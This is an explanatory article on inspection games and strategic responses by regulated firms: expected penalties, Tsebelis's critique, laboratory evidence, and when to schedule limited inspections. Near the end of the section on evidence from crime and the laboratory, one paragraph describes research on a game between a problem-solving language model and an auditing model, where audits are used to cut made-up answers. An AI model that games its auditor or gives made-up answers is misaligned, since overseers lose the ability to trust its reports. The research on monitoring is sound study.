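# Regulating firms that respond strategically to inspections, risk estimates and reporting rules

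## What regulators ask of firms, and what firms know

A safety regulator is a public body that limits how much danger a firm may impose on its workers, customers and neighbours, and checks whether the firm complies. Pipelines, airlines and nuclear plants all have one. Checking is difficult because most of what a regulator learns about danger comes from the firm or from visits to its premises. The firm also knows the rules and can plan around them. Economists and game theorists study how a regulator should inspect, set requirements and ask for reports when firms do this.

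A regulator has three sources of knowledge: inspections, risk estimates and reports. In an inspection, an official might open a restaurant's refrigerator and read the thermometer. The firm itself often makes the risk estimate, as when the builder of a grandstand calculates what load it will bear and gives the council the figure. As an example of a report, a bus company might write to the licensing office that a door came open while the bus was moving. A firm's disclosure of its own violation or incident, like this one, is called a self-report.

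Regulators of dangerous industries rely heavily on firms' own estimates and reports. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board, 2018) describes how the US pipeline regulator reviews documents and sends inspectors into the field, but also requires operators to find and manage risks that the agency would not otherwise know about. Pipelines differ too much in design and setting for one agency to list every hazard. Specialists call regulation risk-informed when its requirements depend on quantitative estimates of risk. Regulators in some industries go further and ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

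Accident records do not give regulators the information they lack, because the worst accidents are rare. Before April 2010 many observers thought US offshore drilling rules were working well, and President Obama said in a speech that technology had made drilling significantly safer. Weeks later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and 11 workers died. The Transportation Research Board notes that the weaknesses of the old rules had not shown up in earlier incident data.

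### The accident rate as a number and as a choice

Suppose a chemical plant stores chlorine next to a town. Similar plants have averaged one serious release every fifty years, a rate of 2% a year, and a release does $100 million of damage, so the regulator calculates an expected loss of $2 million a year. A second relief valve would halve the rate, saving $1 million a year at a cost of $400,000, so the regulator orders it. Inspections make the regulator's estimate of the release rate more precise but do not change the rate itself.

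In a fixed-risk model, the firm's risk and what the regulator is told about it do not depend on how the regulator inspects or decides. Much ordinary risk analysis has this form. *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) gives an example in which a regulator chooses among options with known risk figures. A ban on unacceptable risk leaves Options B, C and D, a principle of never making things worse leaves C and D, and maximizing net benefits leaves only D. The example can keep the figures fixed because its purpose is to show that they do not determine which principle to apply.

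In a strategic model, the firm takes the regulator's rule into account when choosing its conduct and its reports. The plant's manager, for example, decides each day whether to stop production to service the relief valves. With regular servicing the release rate is 1% a year, and with none it is 4%. The 2% in the records is an average over plants that serviced their valves some of the time, and how often they did so depended partly on how often inspectors came. If the regulator is reassured by the 2% and moves half its inspectors elsewhere, the manager services the valves less often and the rate rises towards 4%. The 2% estimate, which was accurate under the old inspection rule, is then too low.

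The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the same distinction by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. You need to know the weight and the slope in both cases, but with a person you also need to know what he expects you to do, because he may step aside or hit back.

Bier and Lin (2013), in *Should the Model for Risk-Informed Regulation be Game Theory Rather than Decision Theory?*, argue that risk analysts too often assume that regulated firms don't respond strategically. In technically advanced industries, the firm often does the risk analysis itself, knows its facility better than the regulator does, and often has a motive to make its risk estimates look good.

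The two kinds of model differ in whether the accident rate changes when the rule does, and an analyst can draw a decision tree for either. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, prove that when one side moves first and the other has a single best reply, an ordinary decision tree gives the same answer as game theory, provided the analyst enters that reply in the tree. Bier and Lin accept this but still find game theory more convenient for the job.

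### A game with four outcomes

Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define a game as a formal description of a strategic situation. Its players are the parties who make decisions, here the plant and the regulator. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome. A game with one player is a decision problem, which is all the regulator faces under a fixed-risk model.

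The table below shows invented payoffs for one day at the plant, in thousands of dollars. Servicing the valves costs the plant 2. If an inspector finds the valves unserviced, fines and repairs cost the plant 10. A visit costs the regulator 1 and always uncovers a lapse in time to prevent harm. A lapse that nobody finds costs the town 4 in expected damage, which the regulator counts as its own loss.

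| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant services valves** | plant −2, regulator −1 | plant −2, regulator 0 |
| **Plant skips servicing** | plant −10, regulator −1 | plant 0, regulator −4 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the regulator stays away, the plant's best response is to skip servicing its valves, since 0 beats −2. But if the plant skips, the regulator does better to inspect (−1 against −4). If the regulator inspects, the plant does better to service its valves. An inspection is then a waste of money, so the regulator does better to stay away, and the plant's best response is again to skip.

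An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and none of the four cells is one. John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. In this game's equilibrium, the regulator inspects one day in five and the plant skips servicing one day in four. Skipping a service then costs the plant 2 on average, the same as servicing, and the regulator loses 1 on average whether or not it inspects.

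The regulator can do better if it can commit to a rule, which means announcing it and keeping to it even when departing from it would later be cheaper. van Binsbergen and Marx show this for an employer who checks on a worker, and the same calculation applies to a regulator and a plant. Suppose the regulator promises to inspect on 21% of days, chosen at random. Skipping would now cost the plant 2.1 on average, so it services its valves every day, and the regulator's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21. But the inspectors now never find anything, so each morning the regulator could save money by cancelling the visit, and a plant that expects cancellations will go back to skipping.

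*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates commitment with Cortez, who burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers, and the Aztecs watching them, knew that retreat was impossible. Few regulators can commit so irreversibly, because they depend on statutes, budgets and reputation, which a later government can change.

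Weak commitment also affects what firms invest in. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes a firm that could spend money now to lower its costs later. Once the costs fall, the regulator is tempted to lower the firm's price cap and take away its gain, and a firm that foresees this may not invest at all. A plant operator who expected a safer design to lead to a stricter limit would have a similar reason not to invest in it.

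### Hidden conduct and hidden danger

In the game above, both sides know every number in the table. A real firm has private information about its own risk. It knows things that the regulator does not about how carefully it behaves and how dangerous its site is to begin with.

The economics of price regulation has the cleanest model of the two together. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Baron and Myerson in 1982 assumed that a firm's costs were "given and immutable", so the firm could hide its costs but could not change them. Laffont and Tirole in 1986 let the firm do both. In a simple version of their model the firm's cost is

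C = β − e,

where β is the cost the firm is born with, so to speak, and e is the effort its manager puts into reducing it. The regulator sees C and neither of the other two.

A safety regulator has much the same difficulty with accident rates as other regulators have with costs. Two plants may have the same middling accident record, though one is an old, corroded site with a meticulous crew and the other is a modern site where the crew cuts corners. The regulator cannot tell from the records which is which, and an order to replace the pipes would be right only for the old site.

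Hidden conduct creates moral hazard, in which a firm takes less care than it should because nobody sees how careful it is and others bear part of the harm. For example, a driver with full insurance parks less cautiously. When the danger itself is hidden, the problem is adverse selection. If the regulator offers lighter treatment to any plant that declares itself low-risk, dangerous plants will do so too, and the plants that get lighter treatment will be more dangerous as a group than they look. Used-car buyers face the same problem when only the sellers know which cars are faulty.

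Solving one problem does not solve the other. With a camera over the relief valves, the regulator could see whether the crew services them, but not whether the pipes under the floor are corroded. A survey of the pipes would detect the corrosion, but the manager would still decide whether to have the valves serviced next month.

Firms can exploit both at once. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) describes a company whose regulator is about to cap its prices. The company persuades the regulator that its costs are high, gets a generous cap, then cuts them sharply and keeps the profit until the cap comes up for renewal, when it claims high costs again.

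In Laffont and Tirole's model, an efficient firm can always pose as an inefficient one, so the regulator has to leave it some profit to get it to reveal its efficiency. Economists call this profit an information rent. Contracts that give every firm the strongest reason to cut costs also leave the largest rents, so the regulator's best option is a compromise in which most firms try less hard to cut costs than they would if the regulator could see everything. Lin (2004), in *Designing incentive systems for risk-informed regulation*, applies this kind of reasoning to safety. In that paper, firms can have any level of risk, and they choose what to disclose once they know the enforcement rule.

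### Gaming and its borders

Gaming means improving the measured or reported result without a matching improvement in the safety it stands for. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a formal version for any rule that scores people and rewards a good score. Write Ŷ for the score and Y for the quality behind it. Adapting to the rule is improvement if it raises Y, and gaming if it changes Ŷ while Y stays where it was. For a whole population facing a rule f, they define the improvement as

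I(f) = E[Y after everyone adapts to f] − E[Y],

where E is the average. If I(f) is above zero the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For the chlorine plant, Ŷ could be its inspection score and Y its chance of getting through the year without a release.

So a result counts as gamed when it improved because something depended on it and safety did not improve as much. This can be legal. After Deepwater Horizon, critics described a "compliance mind-set" among offshore operators, who worked through a checklist of prescribed actions. An operator can complete such a checklist without addressing its largest risks. Miller and colleagues warn that "gaming" usually carries a moral judgement, made from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. The definition used here concerns only what happened to the result and to safety.

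**Honest error.** An engineer leaves a corroded joint out of the plant's risk model because nobody knew about it. The estimate is too low, but this is an honest error because the estimate would have been just as low if no permit had depended on it. Error is harder to tell from gaming when the engineer checks only the results he dislikes. Suppose the permit limit is 2% and the first run of the model gives 3%. The engineer looks for errors, finds a real one that had inflated the figure, corrects it, gets 1.8% and stops. If the first run had given 1.8%, he would not have looked, and any errors that make the figure too low are still there. This is gaming, even though every statement he made was sincere, and a regulator who sees only the final figure cannot detect it.

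**Open non-compliance.** A plant that openly leaves its valves unserviced and pays the fine has broken a rule, but it is not gaming because it has not improved any result. If it forges the service log, it is gaming as well. Missing data is harder to classify. A plant required to take hourly gas readings might take none during start-up, when leaks are worst, and file the sheet with the gaps visible. This openly breaks the rule. It is also gaming if the regulator grades plants on the average of the readings it receives and the plant skips the start-up readings to improve its grade.

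**Lawful adaptation can reduce risk.** Suppose a plant learns that inspectors look closely at relief valves and replaces its old ones to raise its score. This is an improvement because the town is safer, whatever the plant's motive. If the plant instead moves two fitters from the pipework to the valves, its score rises and the valves get safer, but the pipes get worse. Whether the town is safer then depends on whether the valves or the pipes are more likely to fail.

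That last distinction is the hardest to enforce, because the same firm can be on both sides of it. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models parties who can improve and game at the same time, facing a decision-maker who sees only the values they report. Their choice depends on cost and on how far they are from passing. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), those just short of the pass mark prefer manipulation, which may fail, to improvement, which is certain to work but costs more. If this also holds for plants, the regulator should be most suspicious of those that narrowly pass.

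The regulator also cannot settle the matter by measuring only things that cause safety. A tidy service log does not itself prevent releases, but grading the logs will make the valves safer if the easiest way to produce a convincing log is to do the servicing. Miller and colleagues give a worked example with this structure. If forging the log is easier, grading achieves nothing. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that brings about improvement is as hard as discovering the causal relationships among the things the rule measures. A regulator of chlorine plants would have to do much of that work from an accident record with one serious release per plant every fifty years.

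## Does a higher fine reduce violations? The fixed-risk and the strategic answer

Legislators who want fewer violations usually raise the fine. A firm weighs what it gains by breaking a rule against what it could lose, and a larger fine adds to the loss. Whether violations then fall depends on what inspectors do after the increase. Economists and political scientists have given different answers because they make different assumptions about this.

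### The expected penalty

The standard argument comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). In Becker's account, people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The essay covers tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery, and later writers applied the same reasoning to regulated firms.

Take a firm that gains 10 (in thousands of dollars, say) by violating a rule unseen, loses 40 if an inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. Inspectors come with probability q and never miss a violation. On average, violating is then worth

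10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q.

If inspectors come 15% of the time, violating is worth 2.5 and the firm violates. If the legislature raises the penalty so that being caught costs 80, violating is worth −3.5 and the firm complies. In an industry where some firms gain more from violating than others, each increase in the penalty would lead a few more firms to comply.

Becker went on to ask how much enforcement and punishment is worth paying for, and wrote the total loss to society as

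L = D + C + bpfO.

Here O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment, where p is the probability of conviction, f is the size of the punishment, and b is what each unit of punishment costs society. For prison b is above 1, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards. For fines it is about 0, because the money goes to someone else.

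If offenders care only about their average gain, the number of offences depends only on the chance of conviction, p, times the punishment, f. The state can halve p, double f, and get the same number of offences with fewer police. Taken to its limit, this implies a very high punishment that almost nobody receives. The argument is stronger for offenders who dislike risk, since the gamble itself deters them. Becker thought it might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished those few harshly.

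### Inspectors who respond

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that this kind of reasoning treats the police like the weather. The chance of rain doesn't change with a person's decision to go out, but the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how drivers behave, because the police would rather be on the road when people are speeding and elsewhere when nobody is. The expected-utility calculation assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the decision maker does, which is false here. Tsebelis named the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

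Applying the objection to the firm above requires giving the regulator payoffs too. An inspection costs the regulator 5 and an undetected violation costs it 50. A detected violation costs it nothing beyond the inspection.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | firm 0, regulator −5 | firm 0, regulator 0 |
| **Firm violates** | firm −40, regulator −5 | firm 10, regulator −50 |

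This is an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to violate a rule and the other whether to pay for an inspection. As with the chlorine plant, one side or the other would want to leave any of the four cells, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. For the firm to be willing to mix, violating must be worth the same as complying:

10 − 50q = 0, so q = 0.2.

For the regulator to be willing to mix, inspecting must cost the same as staying away. Inspecting costs 5 whatever the firm does. If the firm violates with probability v, staying away costs 50v on average:

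50v = 5, so v = 0.1.

The regulator inspects one time in five and the firm violates one time in ten. The firm's payoffs determine how often the regulator inspects, and the regulator's payoffs determine how often the firm violates.

If the penalty rises so that being caught costs 80, the firm's condition becomes 10 − 90q = 0, and the inspection rate falls to 0.11. The penalty does not appear in the regulator's condition, so the violation rate stays at 0.1.

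The adjustment takes time. On the day the penalty rises, inspectors still come 20% of the time, so the expected payoff from violating falls to −8 and firms comply. After inspectors find nothing for months, the regulator sends them where they are more useful. Once visits drop below 11%, firms gain from violating again. A study that compared violations just before and just after the penalty increase would find a drop, as both Tsebelis and Becker would expect.

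The higher penalty leaves the regulator's total cost at 5 per period. Spending on inspections falls from 1 to 0.56, but losses from uncaught violations rise from 4 to 4.44. Rewarding compliance has the same effect as punishing violations. If the government pays the firm 5 whenever it complies, the inspection rate drops to 0.1 and the firm still violates one time in ten.

The violation rate does depend on the regulator's own payoffs. If a remote sensor halves the cost of an inspection to 2.5, the violation rate halves to 0.05. It also halves if a parliamentary committee makes an undetected violation twice as bad for the agency. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's incentives.

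Tsebelis (1991), in *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries*, applied the objection to a series of formal papers in which firms comply more when fines rise. These papers all assume that the firm minimizes its expected loss for a given probability of getting caught, without explaining where that probability comes from. If the agency chooses the probability to serve its own goals, neither the size of the fine nor the strictness of the standard affects the firm's conduct "under a wide range of conditions". A higher fine or a looser standard leads the agency to enforce less often.

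One violation in ten can be the equilibrium rate without any firm choosing at random. Random violation may seem odd, especially because a firm at equilibrium has no reason of its own to prefer violating one time in ten to one in three. Tsebelis showed that the same frequencies result if firms and inspectors differ slightly in their payoffs and each makes a definite choice, so that one firm in ten violates. They also result if everyone switches to whatever has worked better recently.

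### When the fine matters after all

The result fails if the penalty is small. Suppose a firm caught violating still gains 2 after paying the penalty. It will violate every time, and the regulator, which loses 5 by inspecting and 50 by not inspecting, will inspect every time. Raising the penalty until getting caught is a net loss cuts violations from 100% to 10%, but further increases have no effect. Tsebelis acknowledged this case in a note about firms that violate anyway and take their chances in court. This may be the usual case where fines are low relative to what a large company earns by ignoring a rule.

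The argument is also less secure when a firm can break many rules and the regulator can check many things. Tsebelis extended it to such games by assuming that a two-player game with no equilibrium in pure strategies has exactly one in mixed strategies, which isn't generally true of larger games. Even where his theorem holds, a higher penalty for one violation can make the firm stop committing it, so a plant might stop falsifying its logs but continue to skip maintenance.

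The most important assumption is that the regulator decides afresh each time. If it could commit to an inspection rate, as at the chlorine plant, it would choose one just above 0.2 and the firm would always comply. The regulator's expected cost would be about 1, all of it spent on inspections, compared with 5 in the equilibrium without commitment. If being caught cost the firm 80, a rate just above 0.11 would be enough, and the regulator's expected cost would be about 0.56.

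The table compares these cases, along with a regulator whose budget pays for inspections 15% of the time, whatever the firm does. The cost shown is the regulator's average cost per period.

| How the regulator sets its inspections | Being caught costs the firm 40 | Being caught costs the firm 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15% | always violates; cost 43.25 | never violates; cost 0.75 |
| Decided afresh each time | violates 10% of the time; cost 5 | violates 10% of the time; cost 5 |
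| Lowest rate that deters, announced and kept | never violates; cost about 1 | never violates; cost about 0.56 |

A higher fine reduces violations most when the inspection rate is fixed slightly below the level needed to deter them. If the regulator can commit to an inspection rate, the firm complies under either fine, but the higher fine lets the regulator spend less on inspections. Becker found the same saving in combining high punishments with few police.

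The 1968 essay is closer to the bottom row than to the weather comparison, because Becker has society choose both the probability and the punishment, and offenders respond to that choice. The essay gives the police no reason to depart from the chosen probability later. Tsebelis considered a fully rational police force facing a public that merely reacts, and argued that the outcome would be the same as before. If the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, nobody would speed, and the police would want to cut back. This argument is right if they are free to do so. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agency can keep paying for inspections that find nothing.

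Real agencies are probably somewhere between the rows. A statute may require one visit a year, and a budget may hold staffing steady until the next budget, but an inspector-general who sees a hundred consecutive clean reports will ask why the visits continue.

### Replies to Tsebelis

The first published replies appeared in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a debate in the journal that had carried the original article. William Bianco argued that the game should be modelled as repeated. As *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes his proposal, the two sides could reach an understanding in which one does not offend and the other does not inspect. This avoids the cost of inspections and the pain of punishment, and it can be an equilibrium if the two meet often enough. A harsher punishment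 lowers the number of meetings needed, so it can reduce crime. Tsebelis answered that such deals are unrealistic, and Rauhut and Junker agree, except perhaps in small towns with few police officers.

Regulators, though, often deal with the same firms repeatedly. A nuclear regulator deals with the same few operators for decades, so Bianco's point is stronger there than for street crime. It still depends on two conditions that the game above lacks. First, the firm must gain from being left alone. In the table, a firm that complies gets 0 whether or not an inspector comes, but if visits stopped production for a day, even a compliant firm would gain from avoiding them. Second, the regulator must have some way to learn of a breach when it isn't inspecting, perhaps from a worker or an accident.

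In the same debate, Peter Ordeshook objected that two-person games are not enough for the subject and that the article contained technical errors. Regulation does involve more than two parties. An agency with five hundred plants to watch barely notices what any one of them does, so each plant can reasonably take the inspection rate as given. But the agency does notice their average behavior, so having many plants does not by itself bring back the fixed-risk answer. Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom joined the debate in 1991. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered the critics with two further models, one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs and one with more than two strategies. In both, changing the penalty changes how the police behave but not the level of crime.

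Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs into their components and rebuilt the game using empirical studies. In the rebuilt game, severity of punishment may affect offending, though less certainly than prevention programmes that reward people with no criminal history. Both findings hold only if the authority does not change its level of enforcement. This condition is important because Tsebelis said that a change in enforcement would cancel the effect.

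It still helps to separate the payoffs, because the size of the fine is irrelevant to the violation rate only if the fine affects the firm's payoffs alone. If the agency keeps a tenth of what it collects, or wins praise for large penalties, a higher fine makes inspecting more attractive and violations fall a little. A higher fine could also raise violations if firms fight large fines in court. If each case costs the agency 15, inspecting costs it 5 + 15v on average and not inspecting costs 50v, so the violation rate at which the two are equal rises from 10% to about 14%.

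### Evidence from crime and from the laboratory

Field studies have not settled whether harsher penalties reduce violations. Becker cited work on seven serious crimes across US states that found fewer offences where conviction was more likely and where punishment was harsher, though the chance of conviction usually mattered more. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found the evidence for a deterrent effect of penalties too weak to support any policy. Later surveys have also reached conflicting conclusions.

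Finding no effect of harsher penalties on crime is consistent with the inspection game, but also with other explanations. Offenders may not know the penalty, and legislatures often toughen penalties because crime is rising, which hides any deterrence. Tsebelis accepted that more frequent enforcement does reduce crime, which is slightly awkward for his model because the rates of enforcement and crime are unrelated at its equilibrium. A stable link between them suggests that something other than the police's latest best response, such as a budget, often sets the level of policing.

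Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of legislatures reacting to crime. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports an experiment with 196 students at the University of Leipzig. They first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief, and received 10 if the check uncovered a theft.

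The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points for half of the rounds and 25 for the other half. Some sessions began with the low punishment and the others with the high one, to separate the effect of punishment from that of practice. At equilibrium, thieves should steal half the time under both punishments, while inspectors should check 83% of the time under the low punishment and 20% under the high one. The table compares these figures with the results in Rauhut and Junker. Each range covers the middle half of the single-round averages.

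| Sessions and punishment | Theft: equilibrium | Theft: observed | Inspection: equilibrium | Inspection: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low first: 6 points | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low first: 25 points | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High first: 25 points | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| High first: 6 points | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Harsher punishment reduced inspections, as Tsebelis had argued, and it also reduced theft. In *Crime and Punishment*, an early presentation of the results, Rauhut (2006) reports that theft fell by about 21 percentage points and inspections by about 15. Equilibrium play would have left theft unchanged and reduced inspections by 63 points.

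Theft fell because inspectors were slow to respond to the higher punishment. In the sessions that began with the low punishment, they still checked about a third of the time after the punishment rose to 25 points. Stealing then lost nearly 4 points on average, so many thieves stopped. If inspectors had cut back to checking 20% of the time, stealing would have broken even. The thieves therefore faced something close to the fixed inspection risk in Becker's model.

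Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. They simulated players who choose by a score combining expected gain with a random number. Without randomness, average rates in the simulation match the equilibrium, even though the players don't know their opponents' payoffs and react only to their own past outcomes. When the random number gets about half the weight, the simulation comes close to what the students did. This fit is less impressive because Rauhut and Junker chose both the form of the randomness and the weight that matched best, and they acknowledge that the results depend on that form.

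It is hard to know how far any of this applies to firms. The students had 30 quick decisions to learn from, and Rauhut found that they learned slowly. The inspectors also had less reason to think hard, since a point was worth 2 cents to them and 10 cents to the thieves, according to the 2006 presentation. A company with a compliance department has far more time and money to work out how often inspectors come. But if agencies adjust as slowly as the students did, a higher fine would reduce violations for some time.

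Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory, that crime depends on what inspectors stand to gain. Among 200 new participants, stronger rewards for successful inspections reduced theft, as predicted. They also led to more inspections, which should not happen at equilibrium. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents', so the results support Tsebelis's advice to change the monitoring agency's incentives more than his claim that fines have no effect.

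The same trade-off appears in AI training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a game between a language model that solves problems and another that decides whether to audit the answers. At equilibrium, a stronger penalty for bad answers lowers the audit rate and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues therefore keep adjusting both models' rewards during training to hold the pair near a state with good answers and few audits, although that state is not an equilibrium. On programming tasks with a small language model, this method cut made-up answers by up to 52%. No regulator of firms can change both sides' rewards every few rounds, as a trainer can.

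### Bier and Lin's case for game theory

A firm can respond to a fine by changing its conduct, but it can also respond to a risk limit by changing the number it reports. Bier and Lin focus on this second response. As noted earlier, the firm often does the risk analysis, knows its own facility better than the regulator does, and often has a motive to understate the risk, so the regulator has reason to doubt the figure. Bier and Lin contrast this with the usual view among risk analysts, which treats regulating risk as a matter of decision theory. In that view, the analysis supplies the likelihood and severity of each outcome, and the regulator then uses something like cost-benefit analysis to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

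The first two premises would not be enough by themselves. An expert who knows more than you do and has no stake in your decision is a good person to ask. His mistakes are ordinary error, and a regulator could measure the typical error and correct for it. This correction fails when the expert has a motive to misreport. Suppose that firms with a true risk of 3% a year report 2%, and the regulator notices the pattern and multiplies every reported figure by 1.5. If the firms had made an honest mistake, the correction would fix it. If they had deliberately understated the figure to get under a limit, they will now report 1.3%, and the correction will hurt only firms that report truthfully.

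Bier and Lin say only that the motive exists "often", and how often is a factual question. A company that would lose its plant in an accident wants an accurate risk estimate for its own use, so it may have one even if it sends the regulator a different one.

The main objection, which van Binsbergen and Marx's proof supports, is that decision theory can handle all this if one side moves first and the other has a single best response. In the commitment version of the inspection game, the regulator announces an inspection rate q. Below 0.2 the firm violates, and the regulator's expected cost is 5q + 50(1 − q). Above 0.2 the firm complies, and the cost is 5q. Picking the q with the lowest cost, which is just above 0.2, is an ordinary decision with one decision maker. The condition about a single best response matters because at exactly 0.2 the firm is indifferent, and the regulator cannot be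 sure what it will do.

Bier and Lin accept that the situation they analyse appears to have this form. But they reply that somebody still has to work out the firm's best response, which becomes hard when the firm can misreport in any way it likes. A result in game theory called the revelation principle simplifies the problem by allowing the analyst to consider only games in which firms report their risk truthfully. Without it, the regulator would have to account for every possible deception when comparing rules.

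Bier and Lin make a more modest claim than Tsebelis. They prefer game theory because it makes the right answer easier to find, whereas Tsebelis held that decision theory gives the wrong one. Both can be right because they have different regulators in mind. If the regulator moves first and commits to a policy, a decision analyst who enters the firm's true response in the decision tree will get the right answer. But a regulator that decides afresh each time makes no first move for the tree to start from, and an analyst who uses last year's inspection rate instead will overestimate how much a higher fine reduces violations.

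## Limited inspections: when to inspect and whether to announce it

A regulator that can afford only one inspection a year also has to decide when to make it. The one-period inspection game leaves out this decision, which matters over several periods because a firm that has already been inspected knows it can break the rules for the rest of the year without another inspection.

Melvin Dresher analysed when to use a limited number of inspections in a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum on arms control. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe his game with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the smuggler can break the law in one period. The smuggler knows the number of inspections at the start and learns of each one as it happens. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the game to allow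 several violations, each with a different reward. One of his examples is a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb.

### Four quarters and one visit

Suppose a factory could dump waste in the river in any of four quarters and intends to do so at most once. The regulator can inspect once. If the factory dumps in a quarter when the regulator doesn't inspect, the factory gains 1 and the regulator loses 1. If the regulator inspects in the quarter when the factory dumps, it always finds the waste, the factory loses 1, the regulator gains 1 and the game ends. If the factory never dumps, both get 0.

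The regulator can find its best schedule by working backwards. If it still has its visit in the fourth quarter, it will certainly use it, so the factory stays legal and gets 0. In the third quarter, let p be the chance of a visit. Dumping is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because the factory gains 1 if the visit happens, since it can then dump safely in the fourth quarter, and 0 if it doesn't. The two are equal when p = 1/3, and each is then worth 1/3. The same calculation for the second quarter, with 1/3 as the value of reaching the third quarter with the visit unused, gives p = 1/4. For the first quarter it gives 1/5.

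| Quarter | Chance of a visit, if still unused | Factory's gain from dumping now | Factory's gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5 | 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 3/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The value of the game to the regulator is −3/5. At equilibrium, the factory must be indifferent between dumping and waiting in the first three quarters. If a visit were less likely, the factory would dump at once, and the regulator would want to visit then. If a visit were more likely, the factory would wait, and the regulator would rather save its visit.

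At the start of the year, the visit has a 1/5 chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 2/5 chance of falling in the last. The last quarter gets extra weight to guard against a factory that waits for the inspector to leave and then dumps. That plan succeeds whenever the visit comes before the fourth quarter, which happens three times in five. If the factory couldn't see the visits, the regulator would do best to give each quarter a 1/4 chance, and the factory's expected payoff would be only 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Being able to count visits therefore raises its expected payoff by 0.1.

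The factory randomizes too. In this example, it dumps with the same probabilities of 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 while the visit is unused, and dumps for certain once the visit is over. As a result, the factory dumps without being caught in 72% of years, is caught in 12%, and never dumps in 16%.

### Why the number of intended violations does not matter

Von Stengel proved that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many more times the factory intends to dump. Otherwise, a regulator that didn't inspect in the first quarter would have to guess this number, because it usually wouldn't know whether the factory dumped then.

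A factory that plans to dump twice is still indifferent between dumping and waiting in the first quarter when the chance of a visit is 1/5. If it dumps and nobody comes, it gains 1 and has one dumping left, which is worth 1/2 in the table. If it dumps and the inspector comes, it loses 1. Dumping is therefore worth 4/5 × 3/2 − 1/5 = 1. If it waits and the inspector comes, it can then dump twice safely, for a gain of 2. If it waits and nobody comes, it enters the second quarter with both dumpings left, which is worth 3/4. Waiting is therefore worth 1/5 × 2 + 4/5 × 3/4 = 1. The second dumping adds 2/5 to the value of each choice.

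Dresher had solved the game for a single violation and for a violator who breaks the law as often as possible, but he didn't work out the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had done so, he would probably have noticed that they were identical in both cases. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason for this and found no better explanation than the algebra.

The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to what that violation would have earned, and real penalties may not meet this condition. For example, a flat fine does not meet it when the violations are a series of thefts of growing value. The regulator's best inspection schedule then depends on things it cannot observe.

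The game must also end when the inspector catches the firm. Ferguson and Melolidakis study a version in which it continues. A firm has truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one a day in the river. It loses 1 each time an inspector catches it, and legal disposal costs between 0 and 1 per load. With 20 days, 20 loads, one inspection and a legal cost of 1/2, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game with 20 periods and a penalty equal to the reward, that probability would be 1/21. The probabilities differ because a firm with a load for every day must pay for legal disposal of one more load each day it waits, while a firm that plans to dump only once loses nothing but time.

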